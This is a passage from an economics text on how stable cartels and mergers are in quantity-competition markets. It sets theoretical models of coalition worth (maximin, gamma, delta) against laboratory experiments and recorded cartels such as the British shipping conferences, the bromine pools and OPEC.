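Differences in cost can greatly reduce the number of firms needed for a profitable merger. In Abe's market with one efficient firm, let ε be that firm's cost advantage as a fraction of the gap between a, the price at which demand falls to zero, and its rivals' unit cost. When there are m groups, the efficient firm's group gains by merging with another if ε is below 1 and exceeds

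(m² − 2m − 1) / (3m² − 1).

The threshold is 0.264 for ten separate firms, and it never exceeds one third, however many firms there are. If one firm has a cost of 10 and the other nine have a cost of 36, ε is 26/94, or 0.277, which is above the threshold. The efficient firm and a single partner can raise their joint profit from 1,074 to 1,076 by forming a cartel. If all ten firms had equal costs, a cartel would need nine members to be profitable. Mergers among the inefficient firms lose money unless they leave only two groups in the market, so any other profitable cartel must include the efficient firm.

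Each merger makes the next one easier, because the threshold falls as the number of groups does. The efficient firm can therefore absorb its rivals one at a time until the cartel includes everyone. But a series of profitable mergers need not end in a stable cartel. Abe assumes that the remaining firms stay together after a departure, and finds that the full cartel of n firms then has a stable division only if ε is at least

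(4n − 9) / (4n + 3).

Suppose one firm has a cost of 10 and three others have a cost of 34. Every merger with the efficient firm is profitable, but once all four have joined the cartel, the efficient firm could earn 2,304 by leaving and each of the others could earn 576. These amounts total 4,032, more than the 3,600 the cartel has to divide. If the three rivals have a cost of 50 instead, the efficient firm could earn 2,844 by leaving and each rival could earn 178, for a total of 3,378. The cartel can then give every firm at least what it would earn by leaving. For instance, the division used in Abe's own four-firm example would give 3,000 to the efficient firm and 200 to each rival.

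In both cases, no partial cartel is stable, because its members and the outsiders could gain by merging further. A large cost advantage thus explains why firms merge at all, but not why a cartel with outsiders would last. In this model, it leads to a complete cartel or to one that forms and breaks up again. The required advantage also grows with the number of firms, from 0.2 for three to 0.72 for ten.

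### Three unequal firms

Zhao (2013), in *The Most Reasonable Solution for an Asymmetric Three-firm Oligopoly*, allows all three firms to have different costs and adds the expense of organising the full cartel, such as fees for valuing each firm. An arrangement is stable if no group can gain by forming a new one, assuming that any firms left behind stay together. Zhao finds three possible outcomes:

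- a full cartel, if it is cheap to organise and the cost differences are large
- a cartel of two, if organising all three costs too much and the pair divides its gain suitably
- no cartel, if none of the possible mergers pays.

In the example market, if the first two firms have costs of 10 and 20 and organising the cartel costs nothing, the full cartel is stable once the third firm's cost reaches about 33. If the second and third firms have equal costs, the boundary is 30, the same as under Abe's formula.

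With costs of 10, 20 and 30, none of the three outcomes is stable if organising is free. The firms' claims on the full cartel exceed its profit by 100, so it breaks up. Complete separation does not last, because every pair gains by merging. A pair does not last either, because all three firms together could earn at least 611 more. Zhao acknowledges in a footnote that a market may have no solution, and compares the result to the merger and later separation of AOL and Time Warner.

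The cost of organising a cartel can end this cycle. If setting up the full cartel costs more than 711, about a fifth of its profit, the three firms no longer gain by replacing a pair with a full cartel. All three possible pairs are then stable, however their members divide the gain. The theory predicts that one firm will stay out but not which one. This matters to the firms. Firm 1, for example, earns 1,878 as the outsider but at most 1,572 as a member of a pair.

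With equal costs, no pair gains by merging, so separation is stable if organising the full cartel costs more than 900. Separation can be stable only if the two most efficient firms have similar costs. Zhao shows that some pair always gains by merging if those two firms' costs differ by at least a fourteenth of the gap between a and the lowest cost, or about 8.6 in the example market.

### Two linked markets

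Chakrabarti, Gilles and Lazarova (2020), in *Stability of cartels in Multimarket Cournot oligopolies*, find a similar cycle among three equal firms whose total cost is half the square of their output. With the demand of the example market, two such firms lose by colluding without the third, and a firm outside a two-firm cartel earns 1,350, compared with 1,207 in the full cartel. Separate firms would therefore join the full cartel, one firm would leave it, and the remaining pair would split up.

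The cycle can stop if the same firms also meet in a second market. Each firm's unit cost rises with its total output, so an outsider that expands in one market raises its cost of supplying the other. It therefore expands less when others collude. If both markets have the same demand as the example market, each firm earns a total profit of 1,878 when all compete. Two firms that collude in both markets earn 1,886 each, so they now gain slightly. The outsider earns 2,235, more than the 2,113 it would earn in a full cartel, so it has no reason to join.

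Chakrabarti and colleagues show that, for a range of market sizes, this two-firm cartel is the only stable arrangement. The result holds only if firms cannot pay one another. In the example with two equal markets, a full cartel would earn 332 more than the pair and the outsider earn in total, so the pair could pay the outsider enough to join if payments were possible.

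## Checking the predictions against laboratory experiments

In a laboratory market, subjects run the firms and are paid according to their profits. Experimenters can observe which cartels form, how the members divide the profit, and whether firms accept losses to punish a member that leaves. The table gives the predictions for the example market.

| | Maximin, unlimited capacity | Nash, gamma | Nash, delta |
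|---|---|---|---|
| Can three equal firms hold a full cartel together? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two equal firms merge without the third | No change in worth | Loss of 200 | Loss of 200 |
| Shapley values with costs of 10, 20 and 30 | 1,200 each | 1,797, 1,089 and 714 | 1,828, 1,061 and 711 |
| Response to a firm that leaves | Flood the market | Compete separately | Compete as one cartel |

The last row treats maximin as a forecast of behaviour, but maximin's defenders regard it only as a lower bound. If subjects never flooded the market, that would refute the forecast but not the bound. Experiments with equal firms can't test predictions about how profit is divided, because every method gives equal firms equal Shapley values.

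### Direct tests of the worths

Very few experiments test how an economist should calculate the worths of coalitions. In a common design, which dates from Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering (1954), the experimenter gives the subjects a table of worths and watches them bargain. This can test the core or the Shapley value, but not the method used to calculate the worths. To test that method, the experimenter has to give the subjects a game in which each player's choice affects the others' payoffs, and let them make agreements and pay one another.

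The sociologist H. Andrew Michener and his co-authors ran large experiments on games with side payments for more than a decade. *Effects of core properties in four-person games with side-payments* (Michener, Ginsberg and Yuen, 1979) used 320 subjects to compare the Shapley value, equal division and the nucleolus. The nucleolus is the division that minimizes the largest complaint of any group, where a group's complaint is its worth minus what its members receive.

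The experiment closest to the choice between methods is *A test of the characteristic function and the Harsanyi function* (1987), which compared three ways of deriving worths from the same games. Two were versions of maximin, one limited to fixed choices and the other allowing players to randomise. For example, the firm that earns 1 only by matching its rival's product can guarantee itself nothing with a fixed choice, but 0.5 on average by tossing a coin. The third was Harsanyi's threat function, which accounts for how much a threat hurts the group that makes it. The experimenters calculated the Shapley value and the nucleolus from each set of worths and compared the six predictions with the payoffs that subjects agreed on.

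| Source of the worths | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's threat function | More accurate | More accurate |
| Maximin with randomising | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Maximin with fixed choices | Less accurate | Less accurate |

This is clear evidence against maximin with fixed choices, but maximin with randomised choices gave one of the three best predictions. The result is hard to apply to an oligopoly because, in quantity competition, the alpha and beta worths are equal, so randomising adds nothing and the two versions give the same figures. We can't tell from the experiment whether those figures would predict as well as the randomised version did or as badly as the fixed one.

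Sakurai (1990), in *Modeling Strategic Threats*, again compared maximin with Harsanyi's function and found Harsanyi's significantly more accurate. Michener, Macheel and colleagues (1986), in *Mollifier Representation in Non-Constant-Sum Games*, used five-person games to test maximin against the homomollifier, a function from 1978 that also counts what the other players would lose without the group. The homomollifier predicted better than maximin when combined with the Shapley value, the nucleolus and a third solution concept. It was also closer to the total the members of each group actually received.

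Other experiments of the period compared alpha with beta in four-person games without side payments, where the two can differ. Predictions based on beta were more accurate for all three solution concepts tested, and the beta core was the most accurate. The alpha and beta worths are the same in quantity competition, so this result doesn't help with the example market.

Maximin thus did worse than functions that include what each side stands to lose, which supports the objection that maximin ignores the cost of threats. The results don't show that Nash worths would do better, because none of these experiments included a gamma or delta worth.

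A more decisive experiment would give three subjects costs of 10, 20 and 30 and let them sign contracts and make payments. An equal division would still be ambiguous, because both maximin and a simple sense of fairness predict it, and equal division is a strong focal point in the laboratory, especially when subjects can chat freely. A share of about 1,800 for firm 1 would be more informative, because neither maximin nor fairness predicts it. Distinguishing gamma from Harsanyi's approach would take many groups, since their predictions for firm 1 differ by only 126.

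The attraction of equal shares can also hold a group together when its core is empty. Suppose three players are worth 120 together, the three pairs are worth 100, 80 and 70, and a single player is worth nothing. Giving every pair at least its worth would take a total of 125, so the core is empty. Reinhard Selten proposed in 1972 that groups object only when an equal split of their own worth would make every member better off. On that assumption, a division of 50, 35 and 35 is stable. But this doesn't make the full cartel stable under delta, because a firm that leaves the cartel by itself in the equal-cost market has nobody to share with and expects the whole 1,600.

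### Do separate firms earn the Nash profit?

Nash worths assume that competing groups earn their equilibrium profits. Experiments on ordinary competition can test this assumption, and whether it holds depends on the number of firms.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) studied quantity competition with two to five firms and concluded that "two are few and four are many", as quoted by Fonseca and Normann (2012) in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, output was closer to the collusive level with two firms than with four, and later experiments repeated the finding. In one of them, reported by Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, output became more collusive as the number of firms fell from six to four and from four to two. Another found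 more collusion with two firms than with three, but the difference was not significant when the subjects were managers.

Playing for longer helps two firms collude, but not four. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let subjects play for 1,200 periods. Pairs of firms slowly became more collusive, as in an earlier experiment of the same length. None of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive, and their average output always stayed above the Nash level.

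Small departures from the equilibrium output can change profits a lot. In the example market with four equal firms, each firm sells 24 units in equilibrium and earns 576. If each sold 5 per cent more, its profit would fall by 16 per cent, to 484. A firm considering leaving a four-firm cartel might therefore expect less than its gamma worth, which would make the full cartel somewhat easier to sustain.

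The results for two firms favour the opposite conclusion under delta. When one of three firms leaves and the others stay together, the market has two sellers, and subjects collude without an agreement most often in markets of that size. If both sellers restrained their output, each could earn up to 1,800 instead of the 1,600 it earns in Nash equilibrium. Leaving would then be even more attractive than the delta worth suggests, though a firm that has just left may find it hard to regain its former partners' trust.

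These experiments have no contracts, so their results reflect the difficulty of enforcing collusion as well as the difficulty of agreeing to it. Martinez Martinez and Normann studied the effect of group size in prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if they cooperate. A larger group may make cooperation impossible to sustain in equilibrium, or it may make players less willing to risk cooperating. After controlling for the first possibility, they found that the greater risk explained the effect. A binding cartel agreement would remove that risk, so the decline in collusion as firms are added is weak evidence about which agreements firms would sign.

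### Mergers that should lose money

In *The merger paradox and why aspiration levels let it fail*, Huck, Konrad and colleagues (2007) studied mergers of two firms in markets that began with three or four firms, each choosing how much to produce. Nash equilibrium predicted total output well, but not how the firms divided it. The merged firm produced significantly more than its competitors, and the mergers were not unprofitable.

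In the example market, a small shift in output is enough for this to happen. In Nash equilibrium, the merged pair and the outsider sell 40 units each and earn 1,600 each. If the pair instead sells 45 units and the outsider 35, total output is still 80, but the pair earns 1,800, the same as its members earned before they merged, and the outsider earns 1,400. Either side could gain only 6.25 by switching to its best reply, so subjects who drift away from the equilibrium in this direction have little financial incentive to return to it.

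Huck and colleagues concluded from control treatments that aspiration levels explain the result. Subjects judge their profit against what they are used to, so a merged firm that earns less than its parts did has a reason to try to earn more. Aspiration levels also explained what happened when a new firm entered a market.

This is evidence against the Nash worth of a pair, not only against a detail of the calculation. It doesn't change the gamma core in the equal-cost market, where every pair already receives at least 1,800. Under delta, a firm that leaves would earn 1,400 instead of 1,600, but the core would still be empty because three claims of 1,400 exceed 3,600. If total output stayed at 80, the two remaining firms would have to sell at least 50 units to make the full cartel stable.

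If one firm left the full cartel, the remaining two would remember a joint profit of 2,400, not 1,800, so they could have higher aspirations than a newly merged firm. The firm that left would be used to 1,200 and would have aspirations of its own. Experiments that start from separate firms don't show which side would give way, and subjects' behavior after a merger doesn't show whether they would have agreed to it.

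### Talk without contracts

Fonseca and Normann studied price competition among two, four, six or eight equal firms. Each market had 300 buyers willing to pay up to 100, production cost nothing, and the firm with the lowest price served everyone. In some phases the subjects could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices, but their promises were not binding. The experiment had six markets for each treatment and used 168 students.

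| Firms | Average price without talk | Average price with talk | Average length of an agreement on 100, in periods | Chance of moving from below 99 to 100 in the next period, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 10.8 | 19% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 16.0 | 9% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 4.3 | 4% |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 3.6 | 1% |

Talk raised the price in all 24 markets where it followed a phase without talk. The gain was largest with four firms, because two firms already did fairly well without talking and eight found it hard to maintain an agreement. Fonseca and Normann suggest that firms will form a cartel where talk adds most to profit, which is not necessarily where collusion is easiest.

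The experiment can't distinguish between maximin and Nash equilibrium, because with identical products and equal costs both methods assign zero profit to every group smaller than the full cartel. The low prices in markets where four or more firms could not communicate are consistent with both methods. The results for pairs of firms that could not communicate are a problem for both, since these pairs earned about half the monopoly profit without any agreement.

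Prices also stayed high after subjects could no longer talk. In six further markets with four firms, subjects could talk in the first phase but not in the second. Their average price fell only from 89.0 to 67.0, while firms that had not yet talked averaged 6.0. Experience alone doesn't explain the difference, because in another six markets, where subjects never talked, the average price was still below 6 in the second phase. If firms in a real industry behaved like the subjects who had talked, the end of a formal cartel wouldn't immediately bring their profits down to the Nash level.

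The last column of the table bears on the dispute between Chander and Maskin about whether firms return to a full cartel after talks break down. Chander's argument for gamma depends on firms expecting to do so. In the experiment, firms that were free to keep talking seldom restored a price of 100 in the period after it dropped below 99, and they did so less often as the number of firms increased. This is only a loose test, because some groups had never reached 100, no firm could formally leave the talks, and a binding agreement would have been easier to rebuild.

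### Cartels that leave a firm out

An experiment at the University of Düsseldorf came closer to the theory by making cartel agreements binding. Its 84 subjects played for ten periods in fixed groups of four equal firms, with a price of 50 minus total output and a unit cost of 10. In each period, subjects first said whether they wanted to join a cartel, and those who declined stayed out of it for that period. The volunteers were then told how many of them there were and voted on the cartel, which formed only if they all accepted. Otherwise, all four firms received the profit from ordinary competition. This is the gamma rule, under which one withdrawal ends the agreement.

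| Firms in the cartel | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 59 | 178 |
| 4 | 100 | – |

With these payoffs a cartel of three loses money, so a cartel can form in equilibrium only if it includes every firm. In a second version, the experimenters raised the payoff of each member of a three-firm cartel from 59 to 70, which made such a cartel profitable and also an equilibrium. If firms could commit one after another, as in Bloch's game, the first firm would stay out and leave the other three to collude.

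| | Full cartel formed | Partial cartel formed |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs, no chat | 24% | 1% |
| Original payoffs, chat | 97% | 0% |
| Raised payoffs, no chat | 7% | 13% |
| Raised payoffs, chat | 73% | 10% |

The free-rider problem appears in the markets without chat. When a three-firm cartel became profitable, which should have made collusion easier, the average number of subjects volunteering to join fell from 3.03 to 2.04. With chat, most groups formed the full cartel, even though one firm could have done much better by staying outside a cartel of three. The chat results come from only three groups with the original payoffs and four with the raised ones, so the percentages are rough.

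With the raised payoffs, the volunteers voted down a three-firm cartel more than half the time, with or without chat. Each volunteer then earned 64 instead of 70, and the outsider lost 114 by the market's profit formula. In the chats, subjects said they would reject partial cartels as unfair. Because the same four subjects met for ten periods, the volunteers may also have rejected a cartel to get the fourth firm to join next time.

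A Nash worth with a fixed grouping can't account for such a vote, since it assumes that the three firms take the profitable cartel. But the votes don't support maximin either, because the volunteers punished the outsider by returning to ordinary competition, and the rules didn't allow them to flood the market. The experiment also ruled out side payments. A full cartel earns 400, while a cartel of three and its outsider together earn 388 even with the raised payoffs, so firms that could pay one another might have bought the fourth firm's cooperation.

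Experiments on merger formation found the same free-rider problem, which economists call the insiders' dilemma. Subjects also turned down profitable mergers that required an unequal split. Firms could likewise reject a division based on the Shapley values for unequal costs, even if it accurately reflects each firm's contribution, because the firm offered 714 may object to another receiving 1,797.

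*Partial Cartels and Ringleaders* (Bruttel, Rau and Werner, 2025) reports the most recent experiment on the subject, which compared markets that allow partial cartels with markets in which a cartel must include everyone. Where partial cartels were allowed, subjects could benefit from a cartel without joining it. Individual subjects were less willing to talk in these markets, but talks took place more often. The two findings are compatible because a single refusal blocks an all-inclusive cartel. For example, if each of four firms has a 70 per cent chance of being willing to talk, all four are willing only 24 per cent of the time. If the chance falls to 50 per cent but two willing firms are enough, talks take place 69 per cent of the time.

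Prices rose when enough firms joined the cartel, but Bruttel and colleagues found that they were high only when every firm joined. This fits the quantity model, in which outsiders produce more and erode much of a small cartel's gain. The experiment doesn't test how members would share the profit from a binding agreement.

### Punishment that costs the punisher

The rejected cartels in Düsseldorf show that subjects will sometimes pay to deprive a free rider of its profit. Three firms gave up 18 between them to take 114 from the fourth. Similarly, in the example market with costs of 10, 20 and 30, the threat against firm 3 would cost the other two firms 178 and take away 711. The threat against firm 1 would cost the other two more than it took away. Evidence that people carry out cheap punishments is no reason to expect them to carry out expensive ones, but maximin gives full weight to both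 kinds of threat.

Predatory pricing is a closer parallel to flooding the market, because the predator sells at a loss to drive a rival out. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) remark that earlier experimenters had found it surprisingly hard to get subjects to do this. That counts against maximin as a description of how firms act without commitments. But a predator usually acts alone and hopes to recover its losses later as a monopolist. Two firms that had contracted to flood the market if a third left would face a different choice, and none of these experiments offered subjects such a contract.

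## Checking the predictions against recorded cartels

Historians and prosecutors have documented hundreds of cartels, some of which fought price wars that lasted for years. Nobody can observe what a group of firms would have earned without the others, so we can't use the records to test the worths directly. But the records do show whether, after a firm left, the remaining firms kept colluding, as delta assumes, competed separately, as gamma assumes, or accepted losses to hurt it, as maximin implies if read as a forecast.

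The records are selective. Levenstein and Suslow (2006) point out in their survey, *What Determines Cartel Success?*, that economists mostly study cartels that prosecutors caught or that the law allowed. Across the large samples they compare, the average duration of a cartel ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. In the 19 industries for which they collected detailed histories, the average was 14 years and the median 6, probably because scholars prefer to write about industries with a long history of collusion. A cartel that broke up within weeks because its members couldn't agree on shares would rarely leave a record, so markets with an empty core are likely to be missing from the data.

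Most of these cartels also lacked the binding agreements that the theory assumes. Even where cartels were legal, members usually did not expect a court to enforce the contract. Japanese export cartels of the 1960s and 1970s came closer to the theory because the government actively supported them. One sample of 40 lasted an average of 10 years, the longest of any large sample. Some cartels elsewhere may therefore have broken down because enforcement was weak, not because some group had reason to reject the division of profit.

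### How much of the industry cartels covered

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They averaged 7.4 members, and almost all included every major firm in the industry. For seven equal firms, Ray and Vohra's bargaining game predicts that one firm will stay out, and the delta assumption predicts no stable full cartel. Maximin and the gamma assumption both allow a full cartel, so the figures fit them better.

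This is weak support, because real firms differ in size and cost, and because a cartel with a large outsider may have too little effect for anyone to notice. For example, Monsanto, a large and growing producer of the animal feed additive methionine, refused to join the methionine cartel, which eventually had little effect on the price. When one member, Rhône-Poulenc, faced charges over a vitamin cartel, it told the authorities about the methionine cartel in return for leniency. It did not mention its cartel in methylglucamine, where the two members controlled the whole world market. Levenstein and Suslow's explanation is that only the methylglucamine cartel was still profitable enough to be worth protecting.

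Studies of larger samples had similar results. Three of the studies in the 2006 survey found that cartels lasted longer when they controlled more of the market, and two found that such cartels also earned more. This is consistent with the quantity model, in which a cartel gains less when more outsiders can expand their output.

Some outsiders became serious competitors only after the cartel began. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the cartel ended the following year. None of the methods predicts such a breakdown, because each assumes a fixed set of firms. Cartels sometimes responded by buying the outsiders. The producers of organic peroxides, for example, agreed which member would acquire which competitor. The theory would predict such acquisitions where payments are possible.

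### What happened after disputes and cheating

The table gives the causes of breakdown in three earlier studies of international cartels, by Paul Eckbo, James Griffin and Suslow, as the 2006 survey reports them. Eckbo used two samples.

| Sample | Cartel episodes | Cheating or disagreement | Entry or substitute products | War or other outside shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 44% | 26% | 30% |
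| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 59% | 41% | – |
| Griffin | 54 | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| Suslow | 71 | 24% | 15% | 42% |

Griffin sometimes counted more than one cause for the same cartel, and antitrust action ended the remaining 18 per cent of Suslow's.

The first column of causes combines cheating, which is a problem of enforcement, with disputes over how to divide profit. In the detailed histories, which separate the two, bargaining problems ended about a quarter of 50 episodes and cheating ended only three. Cooperative game theory addresses bargaining, the more common of the two problems.

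Antitrust action ended almost 80 per cent of the 81 recent cartels, and cheating was the main cause in only six. But members often reported the cartels themselves. In the wax cartel, Shell applied for leniency in March 2005, a month after the members failed to agree on prices at a meeting in Hamburg. A cartel recorded as ended by prosecution may therefore already have lost a member that expected to do better outside it.

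Cartel members usually responded mildly to cheating. In the American sugar cartel, firms mostly ignored violations or matched them. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm that had sold well over its quota had to buy from the others at the end of the year. About a third of the 81 cartels had compensation rules of this kind, and only 19 per cent carried out a punishment. Levenstein and Suslow found that retaliation made a cartel more likely to collapse.

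The evidence counts against the idea that firms routinely respond to a violation with the harshest punishment they can inflict. The rarity of punishment doesn't refute maximin, though, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, and the threat of retaliation was present in practically all of these cartels. The link between punishment and collapse also doesn't prove that punishing was a mistake, because cartels already in trouble have more occasion to punish.

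Price wars are also hard to interpret. The Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways in the 1880s, went through several in eight years. Levenstein (1996) recounts in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* that Paul MacAvoy took them as proof that the cartel kept failing. Robert Porter later argued that the wars held the cartel together, because the railways punished suspected cheating by competing normally for a fixed time and then returned to the cartel price. On Porter's reading, the wars were punishments within a repeated game, but they cut profits to the ordinary Nash level, not to the maximin worth.

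When a member openly refused to cooperate, the others sometimes gave up and sometimes carried on. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, collapsed after eleven months in 1990 because one major producer would not cooperate. In the European cartel for insulated heating pipes, the Danish firm Løgstør rejected the terms that the market leader, ABB, proposed. Prices in major markets fell by 20 per cent, but the producers kept meeting, for a while only in twos and threes. The first case resembles gamma, but the second fits neither assumption because the firms fought and negotiated at the same time.

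After most of these breakups, a new cartel formed in the same commodity. Griffin's sample contains seven separate sugar cartels that began between 1926 and 1978. It also contains four copper cartels between 1888 and 1935, and a fifth that began in 1968 and lasted 19 years.

This counts against models in which firms that separate can never reunite, such as Ray and Vohra's 1997 model. It supports Chander's premise that a firm that leaves can come back, although in practice returning could take decades.

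### The shipping cartels

British shipping lines ran cartels, called conferences, on routes from Britain to the colonies and the Far East. The conferences were legal and left contracts, letters and accounts. *Entry and Predation* (Scott Morton, 1996) uses these sources to study 47 attempts by outside lines to enter three routes between 1879 and 1929. Each conference had about five to fifteen members and controlled all scheduled service on its route, so it had to decide whether to fight an entrant or admit it.

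| | Entrant joined the cartel | Entrant left the route | Result unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price war | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| No price war | 28 | 4 | 1 |

The conferences fought 14 of the 47 entrants and eventually admitted 36. In the four cases where an entrant left without a war, the two sides agreed to stay out of each other's territory.

Conferences tended to fight weak entrants. They fought 8 of the 14 lines that were less than five years old, but only 6 of the 33 older ones. Large lines and lines that entered while trade was growing also faced fewer wars. Scott Morton explains the pattern with a model in which the conference doesn't know exactly how long an entrant can hold out. The conference fights if the profit it hopes to recover by driving the entrant out, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds the expected cost of the war. A young line with little cash is cheaper to beat. Personal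 connections may also have mattered. In *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, Podolny and Scott Morton (1999) found that conferences were about 40 per cent less likely to fight entrants whose owners had high social status.

Maximin can't account for this selectivity, because it ignores what a threat costs the firm making it. The method of differences fits the pattern better, and the pattern is also consistent with firms simply pursuing their own profit over several years.

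Strick owned a rival line, and in 1903 the members of the Bombay conference agreed to quote very low rates with the idea of "specially punishing Strick by making him take unremunerative rates". Yet other letters from that summer discuss admitting him to the Bombay trade if he gave up the Persian Gulf. The owner of the Clan Line, a member of the conference, opposed any deal and wanted to fight Strick off. The members were weighing a price war against admitting him, and each would have cost some of them more than others.

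It is less clear whether the conferences accepted losses. A typical war lasted three months and halved the rates to the ports that the entrant served. But carrying extra cargo on a ship that sails anyway costs little, and Scott Morton had no detailed cost figures. Members of the Calcutta conference claimed that they still made a profit during one such war. Conferences could also target their cuts. The South African conference fought one line in 1894 by lowering its rates only on fertiliser and machinery shipped to a single port. The example market has a single price, so outsiders who push it down lose money on everything they sell. The example therefore overstates the cost of a threat in industries where a cartel can charge different customers different prices.

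Many rate wars ended in a bargain. When the Austrian Lloyd line entered the Bombay trade in 1881, the rate fell from 20 rupees to 5, then returned to 20 with the line still on the route. The rate to Yokohama was 480 pence before the 1896 war against the Japanese line NYK, fell to 300, and recovered to only 384 afterwards.

Members who left could force a bargain too. In 1886 the Clan Line demanded a larger share of the tea trade from Calcutta. When the others refused, it withdrew and made its own arrangements with plantations. The conference stayed together, as delta assumes, but granted Clan a larger share in the summer of 1887. The lines also paid one another to stay out of parts of the business, as the theory assumes firms can. For instance, P&O and British India together paid Clan £3,000 a year not to carry passengers.

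Scott Morton chose routes whose conferences remained intact for the whole period, so these conferences are not typical cartels. A line that expected to lose a war would often not have entered at all, and the 47 cases can't show how many potential entrants the threat of war kept away.

### The bromine price wars

In 1885 about a dozen American producers of bromine, an ingredient of nineteenth-century sedatives, formed a pool that sold their whole output through two distributors. The distributors agreed with a German cartel to divide the world market. Levenstein (1997), in *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion*, calculates that the inflation-adjusted price of potassium bromide was 21 per cent higher under this first pool than in the five years before it. The firms' letters and contracts also show why each of six price wars began.

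| Price war | Immediate cause | Length in weeks | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | German firms try to force American firms out of Europe | 22 | 6% |
| 1888 | German firms believe American firms are exporting to Europe | 12 | 4% |
| 1891–92 | The pool expires and members dispute the new terms | 82 | 39% |
| 1902 | Dow, an outsider, signs with rival distributors | 6 | 43% |
| 1903 | Dow tries to raise the price and the pool's distributors refuse | 21 | 0% |
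| 1905–08 | Dow enters the European market and German firms respond | 201 | 57% |

Levenstein attributes the price wars of 1888 and 1902 to the difficulty of monitoring an agreement, and the other four to bargaining over its terms. By this account, the monitoring wars were short and mild and the bargaining wars more severe. The figures only partly support this. The price fell by 43 per cent in the 1902 monitoring war, and not all the bargaining wars were severe, so the contrast rests mainly on the two longest wars.

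The price war of 1891–92 is an unusually direct check on the Nash worths. Levenstein estimates that ordinary quantity competition among 12 producers with the technology of the time would have produced a price of 20.8 cents a pound. The price averaged about 34 cents under the first pool. After that pool expired, it averaged 24.75 cents, with a low of 20, and then about 41 cents under the next pool. So when the whole cartel lapsed, the price eventually fell almost exactly to the level that the Nash calculation predicts for separate firms. The fall took 73 weeks, however, so a firm that expected its Nash profit at once would have been too pessimistic. The episode is a weaker test of gamma, because the agreement expired for everyone and no single firm left the others to choose their response.

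A cartel's membership list can be misleading. Dow, which had a cheaper process than its rivals, never joined the pool, but from 1894 to 1902 it sold its entire output to the pool's two distributors at a fixed price and accepted a limit on its production. Counting only members would give a partial cartel with a large outsider, even though Dow was cooperating by contract. When Dow ended the arrangement in 1902, the pool's contracts with the other American producers also lapsed. After a short price war, Dow and one of the distributors informally agreed not to undercut each other. Prices settled at about 29 cents, well below the pool's level but above the estimated price under ordinary competition.

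The war of 1905–08 looks most like an attempt to hurt an outsider whatever the losses. The German response to Dow's entry into Europe lasted almost four years and drove the price down to 13 cents. But Dow survived, and its ability to keep selling at such prices convinced its reluctant rivals that its costs were low. The two sides then reached a stable agreement to divide the market. Levenstein reports similar fights elsewhere, in which a dissatisfied cartel member publicly cut prices to change the terms of the agreement. Illinois Steel did so in 1896 because it thought the steel rail pool was charging too much, and the pool changed its policy. In such cases, a price war determines what the firm will receive under the next agreement rather than what it could earn without one.

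### OPEC as a game of three players

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is the best-known cartel, but Levenstein and Suslow exclude it from their survey because governments also pursue economic stability and political influence. Shenoy applied maximin worths to OPEC in *A three-person cooperative game formulation of the world oil market* (1980). The three players are the importing countries, assumed to bargain as one buyer, and two groups of exporters, one led by Iran and the other by Saudi Arabia. The Iranian group has a large population and smaller reserves, so it needs revenue soon. The Saudi group has more oil and less need for money.

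In the worst case, importers acting alone get no imported oil, and each exporting group acting alone gets no oil revenue. The two exporting groups can guarantee themselves no more together than separately, because the importers might refuse to buy from either. If these worst-case outcomes are set to zero, each player alone has a value of zero, and so do the two exporting groups together. The value of the importers and one exporting group together is the gain from trade between them, after extraction costs. Shenoy assumes that this gain is larger with the Saudi group than with the Iranian group, and largest when all three trade.

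Shenoy works with symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a coalition of the importers and the Iranian group is worth 60, one of the importers and the Saudi group is worth 72, and one of all three is worth 90. The Shapley value gives the importers 52, the Saudi group 22 and the Iranian group 16. In the core, the importers get at least 42 and could get all 90. They do well because they can play one seller off against the other. If the exporters bargained as a single player, the Shapley value would give them half of the total, 45, compared with 38 separately. They would therefore have a reason to stay together even though the pair is worth nothing without the importers.

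Shenoy asked whether the importers could gain by splitting OPEC through separate deals. The ranking suggests that a divided OPEC would be in a weak position, though all three players would still benefit from a common agreement. Shenoy acknowledged that the assumptions were hypothetical.

That scenario did not occur. The importing countries never merged into a single buyer, and OPEC survived even the war between its members Iran and Iraq in the 1980s, so later events don't refute the prediction. But they show why a worth of zero for the exporters poorly describes the actual oil market. Zero is fair if all the world's buyers bargain as one, because no trade takes place if the talks fail. When many separate countries and companies buy oil, a joint refusal is hardly believable, because it would do enormous harm to every importer. According to Shenoy's introduction, the exporters raised the price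 fourfold and cut production from 1973, and their revenues rose.

The model also leaves out competition between the sellers, since neither exporting group can reduce what the other earns from a deal with the importers. That competition became the main threat to OPEC. Saudi Arabia cut its output sharply in the early 1980s while other members exceeded their quotas. In 1985 Saudi Arabia raised production, and the price of oil fell by more than half within a year. The members agreed on new quotas at the end of 1986. Saudi Arabia flooded the market for a time, as maximin assumes, but it also wanted to regain lost sales and bring the other producers back to an agreement.
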